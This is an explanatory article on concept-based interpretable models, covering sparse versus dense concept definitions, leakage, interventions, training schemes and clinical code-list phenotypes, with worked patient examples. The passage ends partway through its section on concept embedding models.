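# Sparse and Dense Concept Representations in Interpretable Models That People Can Check

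## What is a concept in an interpretable model, and what makes it sparse or dense?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first works out which human-understandable properties, called concepts, apply to an input, and then predicts from those concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, such a model might score "red bill" and "striped chest" and then name the species from the scores. In symbols, the concept definition $g$ turns an input $x$ into concept values $c = g(x)$, and the label predictor $f$ turns those values into a prediction $\hat{y} = f(c)$. If $f$ gets information about the input only through $c$, researchers call the model a concept bottleneck model (CBM).

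The idea was in use by 2009, before it had its current name. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained yes-or-no classifiers for describable aspects of a face, such as gender and age, and used the outputs to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, classified animals for which they had no training images. Their system predicted attributes from the image and then the animal from the attributes, using a table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each animal. Neural networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon became more accurate than such systems, and the approach became less common.

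Two papers revived the idea of predicting from named concepts in 2020, with the aim of making models interpretable. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed that a modern image network could predict named concepts first and base its final prediction on them, with little or no loss of accuracy. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) objected that such models define each concept by a black-box classifier, so nobody can check what the concept means, and proposed using definitions short and plain enough to read.

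### A patient record as an example

Lage and Doshi-Velez, for example, used clinical data from patients diagnosed with depression. For each patient, the input $x$ counts how often each of 989 diagnosis, procedure and drug codes appears in the record over the two years before the first antidepressant prescription. The task is to predict whether a doctor will prescribe an atypical antipsychotic, such as quetiapine, within the following year.

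Clinicians do not reason in billing codes. They reason about conditions, and one of the concepts is "anxiety". Its definition is a list of 11 codes, five for diagnoses such as generalized anxiety and six for drugs such as lorazepam. If the counts of the listed codes add up to at least 1, the concept has the value 1, and otherwise 0. The label predictor is a logistic regression,

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top c + b),$$

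where each concept has a weight in $w$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into a probability. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the weights are 0.8 for anxiety, 0.6 for a hospital visit and 0.5 for addiction, with $b = -1$. A patient with three lorazepam prescriptions, one hospital stay and no addiction codes gets 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of about 60%.

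A person can see from this $f$ in a few seconds that anxiety multiplies the odds of an antipsychotic by about 2.2. Lage and Doshi-Velez base their method on the claim that reading $f$ is enough to understand the whole model, provided that $g$ produces concepts close to the ones the reader has in mind. But adding the code "other insomnia" to the anxiety list might well improve the predictions, since poor sleep is separately related to psychiatric outcomes, and an algorithm that optimizes only for accuracy would add it. The 0.8 would then be partly a weight on insomnia, and nobody could tell that from $f$.

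A clinician can spot a stray code in a list and remove it, but a neural network provides no such list. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues point out in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) that a concept labelled "has stripes" may depend on textures or background cues that accompany stripes, even when people supplied the training labels, and that users of an ordinary CBM have no direct way to find this out.

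### Three meanings of "sparse"

Researchers use the word "sparse" for at least three independent properties of such models. First, a concept's definition can be short, as with 11 codes out of 989. The opposite is a dense encoding, in which many numbers contribute to each concept. Second, a concept's value can be 0 or 1 (a hard concept) instead of a probability or other real number (a soft concept). Third, a prediction can use only a few concepts, however each is defined. The patient model above has all three properties, so they are easy to confuse. The three variants below have exactly one each.

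| How the model handles "anxiety" | Short definition | 0/1 value | Few concepts per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weighted list of 11 codes gives 0.73; $f$ adds up 300 conditions | yes | no | no |
| A neural network reads all 989 counts and rounds its output to 1; $f$ adds up 300 conditions | no | yes | no |
| A neural network reads all 989 counts and gives 0.73; $f$ uses three conditions for this patient | no | no | yes |

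Published systems mix these properties in different ways. As a baseline, Lage and Doshi-Velez fitted a logistic regression for each concept and passed its probability to $f$. A penalty left each regression with about as many codes as their own lists, so the definitions are short but the values are soft. They remark that the probabilities give this baseline an advantage in prediction and make it slightly less interpretable. Their concept "gender-female" has a long definition, but its value is still 0 or 1. They had deliberately deleted the recorded gender from the data, so they had to piece the concept together from proxies, and their handwritten definition has 70 codes, which a person can read but not quickly.

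In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues built concept bottleneck models with six yes-or-no concepts, few enough to take in at a glance. Each concept comes from a classifier on top of a neural network's internal activations, so nobody can read its definition. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from a large pool of unnamed patterns found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a dense activation vector as a few active units from a large dictionary. It selects a small subset of these patterns for the task and varies how many it uses from one input to the next. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a typical prediction depends on about ten concepts, and keeping only the five largest contributors preserves the full accuracy of 76.46%. This result shows how few concepts a prediction needs, but not how the network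 computes them.

### Semantic alignment, faithfulness and spurious correlation

Semantic alignment is the degree to which a model's concept applies where people would say it applies. *GlanceNets* (2022) treats a learned representation as interpretable only if it has this alignment, meaning that it shares the user's semantics or comes close enough for the model and user to communicate. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) also treats the interpretability of concepts as alignment between the machine's representation and the person's.

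The usual estimate of alignment is concept accuracy, which is how often $g$ agrees with human labels on examples kept out of training. Koh and colleagues caution that if these examples share the quirks of the training data, a $g$ that has learned a spurious correlation can still score well. A spurious correlation is an association that holds in the training data but is not part of the concept or the task and may fail elsewhere. Suppose one hospital gives sleeping pills to nearly all its anxious patients. A $g$ that predicts anxiety by counting sleeping pills will agree with the clinicians there but make errors at a hospital that prescribes them differently.

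Faithfulness is the degree to which the concepts a model shows are the ones its prediction depends on. *FACE* (2025) describes it as how well an explanation matches the model's actual decision process. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for separating faithfulness from the other virtues of an explanation and treating it as a matter of degree, because no method may be able to meet a yes-or-no standard. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) quantifies faithfulness with a surrogate, which computes an output from the explanation alone, and a metric for how far that output is from the model's.

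A model can be aligned without being faithful. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts covers. In training, the model can learn to encode information about spread in its concept scores. This is an instance of leakage, where a concept's representation carries information beyond the concept's true value. The tumor grade shown to the clinician may be correct, but the recommendation also depends on information the clinician cannot see.

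A model can also predict entirely from concept scores that mean nothing. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models that compute concept scores from the internal activations of an already trained image network. They replaced the learned rule for the scores with random coefficients, and the meaningless scores that resulted still supported competitive accuracy. Enough random combinations of the activations preserve nearly all the information in them, so a label predictor can in effect reconstruct the activations and classify from those. Whether to call such a model faithful is partly a matter of taste, since its predictions do depend entirely on the displayed scores, but a person learns nothing from seeing them.

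Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept projection "faithful" when it minimizes the expected error between predicted and true concepts. This is the same property as semantic alignment, so the different terms can mislead readers.

One problem is that the number shown to a person may not be the number that $f$ receives. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a general form of concept-based model in which $g$ produces a vector of $m$ numbers for each of $k$ concepts (a concept embedding when $m > 1$). A scoring function $s$ reduces each vector to one score between 0 and 1 for the person to look at, while $f$ uses the vectors. In the simplest CBM, $m = 1$ and $s$ changes nothing, so the person and the label predictor get the same number.

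### The CUB bird dataset

Most experiments on CBMs use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph has yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes how a single annotator labelled each image and added a certainty score from 1 (the attribute is not observable) to 4 (definitely). The annotators were crowdworkers, not bird experts, and they used different labels for the same color, such as red and rufous for a belly.

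Koh and colleagues cleaned this up by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, all crows get that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which left 112. They call the discarded attributes "too sparse", meaning rare, which is a fourth use of the word. Later papers use either 112 or 312 attributes, so it helps to check which before comparing two results.

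After the majority vote, the concept labels depend only on the species, not on the photograph, so a female or young bird gets the majority's plumage labels even when it looks different. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that the vote improves overall performance but warns that it can harm fairness.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a chosen or correct one and recomputes the prediction. If the clinician in the patient example knows that the lorazepam was for seizures, she can change "anxiety" from 1 to 0. The sum then drops from 0.4 to −0.4, and the probability falls from 60% to 40%. Bogani and colleagues give a similar example in which a model fails to detect a bird's striped chest and predicts the wrong species. When a user switches "striped chest" on, the model predicts the correct species.

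Koh and colleagues tested the procedure on knee x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. Replacing two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. In two of the three training schemes for the bird task, $f$ takes unbounded scores instead of zeros and ones, so no number obviously means "yes". The researchers used the 95th percentile of that score over the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They also corrected related attributes together (all the wing colors at once) and left out any attribute that the photograph does not show.

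An intervention changes a number inside the model without changing the patient. If swelling predicts arthritis but doesn't cause it, correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga lists three things that researchers measure in these models: the accuracy of the final prediction, the accuracy of the concepts, and intervenability, meaning whether predictions improve as a person intervenes to supply more correct concepts. Measuring intervenability can reveal when a model's concept scores have no connection to how it reaches the label.

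### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck model

Each training example $i$ usually consists of an input $x^{(i)}$, human labels $c^{(i)}$ for its concepts, and an outcome $y^{(i)}$. Let $L_C$ be the total error over all concepts and $L_Y$ the error on the outcome. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

Independent training fits the two parts separately:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x^{(i)}), c^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big).$$

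Here $f$ learns from true concept values, although in use it will get the guesses of $g$. Sequential training keeps the same $\hat{g}$ and fits $f$ to those guesses:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big).$$

Joint training fits both at once:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x^{(i)}), c^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

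The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the concepts get in training. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards 0, the model approaches an ordinary network with no concepts, and as it grows, the model approaches one trained sequentially.

On the bird data, independent and sequential training gave error rates of 24.0% and 24.3%, joint training 19.9%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. Joint training does better than the other two schemes because it can adjust the concepts to help predict the label. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but that the inputs $f$ receives in training differ from those it receives in use. Sequential training removes this mismatch. Names in this literature often cover both the training scheme and the type of concept value. Parisini and colleagues use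 "hard CBM" for a model with 0/1 concepts and independent training, and "soft CBM" for one with probabilities and joint training.

The distortion shows up when the model's predicted concept values are replaced with the true ones. On the knee x-rays, independent training did slightly worse without this intervention, but better once all ten concepts had their true values. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a small $\lambda$ of 0.01, putting in the true concepts made its predictions slightly worse. The model's concept values had drifted away from the concepts they were named after, and $f$ had learned to use the drifted values.

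All three schemes need someone to label the concepts of each training example, which for patients means going through charts. Lage and Doshi-Velez avoid this by asking a person yes-or-no questions about codes, such as whether lorazepam belongs under "anxiety". The algorithm refits $f$ after every yes.

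## How can a concept be defined as a short list of features?

Lage and Doshi-Velez took their form of definition from medicine. Researchers who study health records often need to find everyone with a certain condition among millions of patients, which is too many charts to read. Instead, they write a rule, called a computable phenotype, that uses the codes in each patient's record. The simplest rules add up the codes for the condition and compare the total with a threshold.

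### Counting codes in clinical records

*Validation of Electronic Health Record Phenotyping of Bipolar Disorder Cases and Controls* (Castro, Minnier and colleagues, 2015) gives three rules of this kind, written for a Massachusetts health system with 4.6 million patients. The strictest required at least three bipolar diagnoses, plus either treatment at a specialist clinic or a prescription for lithium or valproate. A broader rule required two diagnoses more than a month apart and two drugs for the disorder. The loosest was the same, except that both diagnoses could come from a single episode of care. All three also required bipolar diagnoses to predominate over competing ones such as schizophrenia and depression.

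Clinicians then interviewed patients without knowing which rule, if any, had selected them. Of the patients who met the strict rule, 79% had bipolar disorder. The figure was 62% for those who met the broad rule but not the strict one, and 50% for those who met only the loosest, though that group had just eight people. Among everyone who met the broad rule, including those who also met stricter ones, it was 80%. These percentages cover only patients selected by a rule, so they don't measure how many people with bipolar disorder each rule missed.

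Castro and colleagues warn that studies that treat one or two instances of a diagnostic code as proof of illness probably include many false positives. They also note that interviews are an imperfect standard. In field trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, pairs of clinicians who saw the same patient within two weeks had a kappa of only 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) for bipolar I disorder. A concept definition therefore can't agree with clinicians' judgments much better than clinicians agree with each other.

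Chen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic validation of bipolar disorder identified by automated phenotyping*, compared the DNA of the patients each rule selected with that of conventionally diagnosed patients from earlier studies. The genetic correlation, which is 1 when the same inherited influences affect both groups, was 1.00 for the strict rule and 0.74 for the broad one. They found no heritability for the loosest rule, but they had only 408 such patients and the estimate is very uncertain.

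Bigdeli, Voloudakis and colleagues (2022), in *Penetrance and Pleiotropy of Polygenic Risk Scores*, could measure the effect of requiring a second bipolar code because they had interview-confirmed diagnoses for 9,378 US veterans, 5,425 with bipolar I disorder and 3,953 with schizophrenia. Requiring one code includes 96.6% of the bipolar patients, but also 42.3% of the schizophrenia patients. Requiring two still includes 95.7% of the bipolar patients and lowers the other figure to 29.2%. The second code therefore excludes 47 true cases and 520 false ones. They concluded that two codes gave the best balance. The tradeoff could differ in a general population, since everyone in this sample had a serious mental illness, or for a condition that doctors rarely code twice.

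A written rule is also easy to use at another hospital. In *Development and multi-site external validation of a generalizable risk prediction model*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2024) applied the broad bipolar rule to 3.5 million records at three US health systems and found 12,533 cases.

### A matrix of zeros and ones

Lage and Doshi-Velez write all their concept definitions as a single matrix $A$ with a row for each of $D$ features and a column for each of $C$ concepts. An entry $A_{ij} = 1$ means that feature $i$ is on the list for concept $j$, and every other entry is 0. If $x_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs in the record, the rule from the patient example (one occurrence of any listed feature is enough) becomes

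$$c_j = \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{D} A_{ij}\,x_i \ge 1\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The psychiatric data have 989 codes and four concepts, so $A$ has 3,956 entries. In the handwritten definitions that serve as the truth in the experiments, 113 of these are 1: 11 codes for anxiety, 13 for addiction, 19 for hospital or emergency visits and 70 for female gender. On top of the concepts sits the same logistic regression as before.

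This is simpler than the rules doctors use. Lage and Doshi-Velez fix the threshold at one and allow no negative entries in the matrix, so one code is enough to assign a concept and no code can rule it out. Such a list cannot express "lorazepam, unless the patient has epilepsy", whereas the bipolar rules could discount patients with too many competing diagnoses.

### One record worked by hand

Suppose a patient's record contains one prescription for lorazepam, which a doctor gave for a seizure, two entries for "other insomnia" and one emergency visit. The patient does not have anxiety. In the anxiety column of $A$, lorazepam has a 1 and the other two codes have a 0, so the total is

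$$1 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 + 0 \times 1 = 1.$$

With a threshold of one code, the model marks this patient as anxious, which is a false positive. A threshold of two codes would avoid it.

A second patient does have anxiety. A doctor recorded generalized anxiety once, and the patient then saw a private therapist whose visits don't appear in the hospital's system. The total is again 1, so the threshold of two that fixed the first record misses this patient, and no other threshold gets both right. The table adds two more invented patients.

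| Patient | Total of listed codes | Has anxiety | Threshold of one | Threshold of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lorazepam prescription, for a seizure | 1 | no | false positive | correct |
| One anxiety diagnosis, then private therapy | 1 | yes | correct | miss |
| Three lorazepam prescriptions, for epilepsy | 3 | no | false positive | false positive |
| Anxiety treated only with a drug not on the list | 0 | yes | miss | miss |

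The epilepsy patient passes both thresholds because the rule counts every occurrence of a code. A rule that required two different codes would classify this record correctly. Only a longer list would catch the last patient. A reader can work this out from the list and the records, without running the model.

### How the algorithm builds a list

The stated goal is to make the predictions as accurate as possible while keeping $f$ and $g$ interpretable and $g$ intuitive, meaning that $g$ matches concepts the person already has. Using a logistic regression for $f$ and a matrix of zeros and ones for $g$ makes both interpretable. Whether $g$ is intuitive can't be calculated from the data, so the algorithm needs a person's judgment. Lage and Doshi-Velez count $g$ as intuitive if the person has accepted every 1 in the matrix.

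The person begins by naming one seed feature for each concept, such as "generalized anxiety" for anxiety. A clinician can do that easily. The hard part is recalling the long tail of other relevant codes, such as alprazolam and lorazepam, and here the algorithm helps. For one concept at a time, it repeats these steps:

1. It tries each remaining code on the list in turn, leaving the weights in $f$ alone, and measures how accurate the predictions would be.
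2. It keeps the best 5% of the codes, about 49 of the 989.
3. From these it proposes the one that the person seems most likely to accept.
4. The person accepts or rejects the code. After a yes, the algorithm adds the code to the list and refits $f$. After a no, the list stays as it was, but the answer informs later proposals.

Leaving $f$ unchanged in the first step saves time, and a proposal for the restaurant data took about two seconds on one processor core. After a fixed number of proposals, the algorithm moves on to the next concept, so the person does not have to keep switching between concepts. If no remaining code would improve the predictions, the person gets no question.

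The guess in step 3 comes from a Gaussian random field, a model in which similar items tend to get similar answers. Lage and Doshi-Velez measure the similarity $J$ of two codes by Jaccard similarity, which is 0 if the codes never turn up in the same records and 1 if they always turn up together. Write $a$ for the possible answer on a new code $i$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $a_{i'}$ for the answer the person already gave on code $i'$. In its standard form, the model gives each answer a probability

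$$P(a) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i'} J_{ii'}\,(a - a_{i'})^2\Big).$$

If $a = 1$, only the rejected codes contribute to the sum, and if $a = 0$, only the accepted ones do. The odds of a yes are therefore $\exp\big((S_{\text{acc}} - S_{\text{rej}})/2\big)$, where $S_{\text{acc}}$ and $S_{\text{rej}}$ are the code's total similarity to accepted and rejected codes. A code's odds rise if it often appears alongside generalized anxiety and fall if it often appears alongside a rejected code. The seeds of the other concepts count as rejections from the start.

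### Why a useful code can be the wrong code

The "other insomnia" code from earlier would do well in the first step, but a clinician should still reject it for "anxiety". Suppose a patient has an insomnia code, a hospital stay and no anxiety codes. With the invented weights from the patient example (0.8 for anxiety, 0.6 for a hospital visit and a constant of −1), the sum is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the model predicts no antipsychotic. Adding insomnia to the anxiety list raises the sum to 0.4 and flips the prediction. If most of the patients whose predictions flip did go on to get an antipsychotic, accuracy rises. The model has no insomnia concept, so the insomnia code can affect its predictions only through another concept's list.

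A clinician would not include insomnia in the anxiety concept, because sleeping badly is not the same as having anxiety, even though both may affect the outcome. It would probably be better to give insomnia its own concept and weight, but the algorithm cannot do that because a person fixes the set of concepts at the start.

Keeping a model small does not ensure that its features describe the concept. Walsh and colleagues used a penalized regression, which sets most weights to zero, to pick the strongest predictors of a bipolar diagnosis at each of their three health systems. The three top-ten lists overlapped little and included gentian violet, witch hazel and clove oil, and they don't describe anything a psychiatrist would recognize.

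Lage and Doshi-Velez built an artificial data set to show why their algorithm needs both rankings. In it, two concepts affect the outcome in the same way, as anxiety and insomnia might. Each concept also covers two groups of features that rarely occur together, as the codes for type 1 and type 2 diabetes might. When ranking by accuracy alone, the algorithm proposed features of the wrong concept because they predicted the outcome equally well. When ranking by likely acceptance alone, it found features that often occur with the seed but could not reach the concept's other group. With four proposals per concept, combining the rankings got 99.4% of concept values right, compared with 97.8% for accuracy alone and 89.2% for acceptance alone.

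### Results on restaurants and patients

The main experiments used two real data sets. The first covers 7,496 restaurants on the review site Yelp and records how often each of 1,228 words occurs in a restaurant's reviews. The task is to tell well-rated restaurants (at least 4 stars) from badly rated ones (at most 2), and the concepts are "mention of service", "positive ambiance" and "positive food texture". The second is the psychiatric data, which cover 9,802 patients. Both data sets have equal numbers of the two outcomes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

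The experiments used a simulated user instead of real users. The first author wrote a list of features for each concept, with input from a psychiatrist for the clinical ones, and the simulated user accepted proposals that were on the list and rejected all others. Each run allowed 10 proposals per concept, or 30 questions for the restaurants and 40 for the patients. Lage and Doshi-Velez averaged the results over 25 random choices of seed features.

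They compared the lists with two other interactive methods. In active learning, the algorithm picks whole examples for the user to label ("does this patient have anxiety?") and uses the answers to fit the earlier baseline, a sparse logistic regression for each concept. In the topic model, each concept is a group of words or codes that often occur together, and the user's answers determine which features anchor which topic. The last three rows of the table are models without concepts. The sparse logistic regression among them could use only about as many raw features as the other models had concepts.

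| Method | Restaurants: concept accuracy | Restaurants: prediction accuracy | Patients: concept accuracy | Patients: prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.606 |
| Active learning | 0.612 | 0.753 | 0.598 | 0.581 |
| Topic model | 0.596 | 0.811 | 0.648 | 0.611 |
| Sparse logistic regression | – | 0.696 | – | 0.588 |
| Neural network | – | 0.909 | – | 0.635 |
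| Random forest | – | 0.935 | – | 0.670 |

The lists match the intended concepts best on both data sets, by 0.095 on the restaurants and 0.13 on the patients, but they do not predict best. The topic model predicts better than the lists on the restaurants and about as well on the patients. The random forest, which averages hundreds of decision trees and is not interpretable, predicts better than the lists by 0.155 on the restaurants and 0.064 on the patients.

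The concept accuracies need some care because the "true" concepts in these experiments are themselves lists with an at-least-one rule. The winning method has exactly this form, while its rivals have to approximate it with weights or topics. A doctor's judgment of who has anxiety would not follow such a rule, as the worked records show. I expect the accuracy gap to be smaller against labels from real charts, but the experiments don't measure by how much.

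The simulated user also never accepts a feature that is not on the true list. Whenever the learned list marks a concept as present, the true list does too, so every error is a miss. With one seed and at most 10 additions, a list cannot cover the 70 codes for female gender, and patients whose records contain only the codes left out get a 0. Real users would introduce false positives as well.

Lage and Doshi-Velez printed the five strongest words for each restaurant concept, taken from the run with the highest concept accuracy. For food texture, the rival methods included some unrelated words. The topic model had "vegas" alongside "creamy" and "texture", and active learning had "addition", "perhaps" and a misspelled McDonald's alongside "creamy". The unrelated words probably help to predict ratings, or happened to be common in the few labelled examples. The feature list for the same concept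 was "juicy", "moist" and "creamy".

The list for "mention of service" in that run contained only one word, "reservation". The word belongs there because it was on the handwritten list. But a concept that is on only when reviewers write "reservation" is closer to "takes bookings" than to "mentions the service", and a reader who saw only the name and the weight would misunderstand it. Approving each item on a list does not guarantee that the whole list means what its name suggests. At least when the definition is readable, anyone who looks at it can see the problem immediately.

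Lage and Doshi-Velez tested whether it would be simpler to write the lists by hand. They drew features at random from the handwritten lists and tracked prediction accuracy as the lists grew. On the patient data, some concepts needed up to about 50 features to match what the algorithm achieved with 10 proposals each. Only the list for female gender is that long, so the algorithm's advantage comes largely from one concept. Random order also poorly reflects how a clinician would write a list, since a clinician would start with the obvious codes.

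On the restaurant data, the handwritten lists never matched the algorithm's accuracy, no matter how many words they included. Lage and Doshi-Velez infer that some words belong to a concept but hurt the predictions, and that their algorithm avoids adding them. This improves accuracy, but it also means that the algorithm selects the members of a concept that suit the task. The resulting list can be a biased sample of the concept even if every word on it is sensible.

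Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that they don't know how accurately people would answer the algorithm's questions. They cite user studies in which people labelled features much faster than whole examples, but faster labelling isn't necessarily accurate. A person may accept a code that seems right but makes the definition worse, such as lorazepam in a hospital that prescribes it mostly for seizures. Even with a user who never errs, concept accuracy is 0.778, so the model gets more than one in five concept values wrong. That is a moderate match at best for a method in which people read only $f$.

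### Lists that language models propose

A language model trained on medical text can connect codes with conditions without using patient records. Since 2025, several groups have used such models to propose what a definition should contain.

*Phecoder* (Bennett, Tomasi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the feature lists described above. The system turns the name of a condition and the official descriptions of 67,632 diagnosis codes into vectors, then ranks the codes by how similar their vectors are to the name's vector. An expert then reviews the top-ranked codes. Specialists had already compiled lists of codes by hand for 1,125 conditions. When the system combined several models, its top 100 codes for a condition included a median of 89% of the codes on the specialists' list. It also found codes that the specialists had left out. For opioid use disorders, a clinician judged 17 additional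 codes relevant, including one for adverse effects of heroin in therapeutic use.

The clinician rated each code as relevant, possibly relevant or not relevant. When Bennett and colleagues added only the relevant codes, the number of matching patients in a large veterans' database typically hardly changed. When they also added the possibly relevant codes, the number roughly doubled, and for eating disorders in men it grew at least thirteenfold. They caution that these numbers are not estimates of true cases. A single reviewer made all the ratings, so one person's judgment about which codes belong on the list could multiply the number of patients who match the concept.

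*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) uses data to accept or reject proposed rules. Its system, AgentScore, builds checklists that predict an outcome directly, but they have the same form as a concept with a threshold. Each of $M$ yes-or-no rules is worth one point, and the checklist predicts "high risk" if a patient scores at least $N$. A language model proposes rules such as "lung function at most 50% of the predicted value". A fixed program keeps a rule only if it has some predictive value alone and does not overlap too much with the rules already in the pool. A second language model removes rules that make no clinical sense, and a third assembles the checklist.

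The checklists averaged an AUROC of 0.71 across eight hospital tasks. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.) Logistic regression reached 0.72 and decision trees 0.73, while an earlier method that could only choose among ready-made rules reached 0.62. When Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues removed the checks against data and let one language model write the checklist freely, the average fell to 0.59. A language model can evidently produce plausible rules easily, but many of them don't predict much.

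One of the checklists, for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, has four rules, and two points mean high risk. One rule gives a point for lung function of at most 50% of the predicted value, and another gives a point for at most 30%. A reader can therefore see that a patient at 28% counts as high risk from a single measurement, although the checklist appears to require two separate signs. Eighteen clinicians were told to assume equal accuracy when comparing AgentScore's checklists with those of a method that uses weighted points. In 85% of the comparisons, they found AgentScore's closer to the reasoning in clinical guidelines. This was a judgment about style and does not show that the clinicians would have spotted a bad rule.

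A definition can also be a short computer program. In *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension*, Aldeia, Herman and La Cava (2025) asked language models to write one for each of several blood pressure conditions. The simplest target was again a threshold of two or more diagnosis codes for hypertension. For harder conditions, they ran the program on patients whose charts a physician had reviewed, showed the model up to 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, and asked it to improve the program. They repeated this for at most 10 rounds.

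For treatment-resistant hypertension, the program that Aldeia and colleagues present as final came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and had 59 elements, against 5,539 for a random forest. On 300 new patients it scored 0.79 on a measure that combines false positives and misses (the area under the precision-recall curve), where guessing would give about 0.24 and the random forest reached 0.90. Another GPT-4o program, from a prompt that named the condition without defining it, scored 0.86. When Aldeia and colleagues tuned the numbers in the final program on data, its score rose to 0.85, but one of its rules was reversed. The language model had written that more than five high readings on two blood pressure drugs should add 0.1 to the probability, and after tuning the same rule subtracted 0.16. There may be a good reason, since a patient on two drugs has not yet failed on three. A physician reading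 the program would still want to know the reason, and can ask because the number is visible. Some of the weaker language models' programs gave the features random weights, which are just as easy to spot.

Newer models still need supervision for this work. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* (2026) tested two frontier models on turning existing descriptions of five conditions into working database rules. Both captured the main logic from structured text but did much worse when they had only a diagram. The main obstacle was the quality of the documentation, more than the models' ability.

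### Features that mean something on their own

All these methods assume that a person can look at one feature and decide whether it belongs. Rossberg (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, measures this with a questionnaire. It asks people to rate a single feature, such as a credit score in a loan decision, on whether they know what it measures, can tell a high value from a low one, and could easily find a definition. Diagnosis codes do well by this standard, at least for clinicians, because each has an official description.

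Words work less well as features because their meaning depends on the words around them. The restaurant data include only how often each word occurs, so a review that calls a place "the least welcoming in town" activates the concept "positive ambiance".

A short list of pixels cannot define a concept such as "red bill", because each pixel gives the brightness at one position and the bird's bill will be at a different position in the next photograph. A list of 11 pixels would be as short as the list of 11 anxiety codes, but nobody could tell whether it described a red bill.

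## How do neural networks define concepts, and what can a person check in them?

For concepts such as "red bill", researchers let a neural network learn the rule from examples. The resulting dense encoding depends on many learned weights, often millions, and a person cannot approve or reject them one by one as a clinician can with diagnosis codes.

### One score per concept

Koh and colleagues start from an ordinary image network and resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, which makes 112 units for the birds. Training pushes each unit's output towards the human labels for its concept. For a photograph $x$, unit $j$ produces an unbounded score $\ell_j(x)$, and the function $\sigma$ from the patient example turns it into a probability:

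$$\hat{c}_j = \sigma(\ell_j(x)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell_j(x)}}.$$

A score of 2 for "red bill" becomes a probability of 88%. A person can read each unit's name, its value for this photograph and, on the bird task, the weight that $f$ gives it for each species, but can't read the steps from pixels to score. Each unit's name is only the heading of the label column that the researchers used to train it.

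In 2020 the main worry about such models was that they would predict badly. On the birds, the jointly trained CBM was about 80% accurate, within 2.4 points of an ordinary network, and only 3.1% of its concept predictions were wrong. On the knee x-rays its typical error was 0.418, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.441. A CBM built on a modern pretrained network has since reached 88.9% on the same bird species (Ramachandram, 2026, *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*).

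### Two vectors per concept

One number per concept can be too little if the concepts leave out something that the label depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, therefore gave each concept $i$ two vectors, $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^+$ for when it is present and $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^-$ for when it is absent. The network computes both from the image. A small scoring function takes the two vectors and outputs a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present, and the model mixes the vectors in that proportion:

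$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^+ + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\,\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^-.$$

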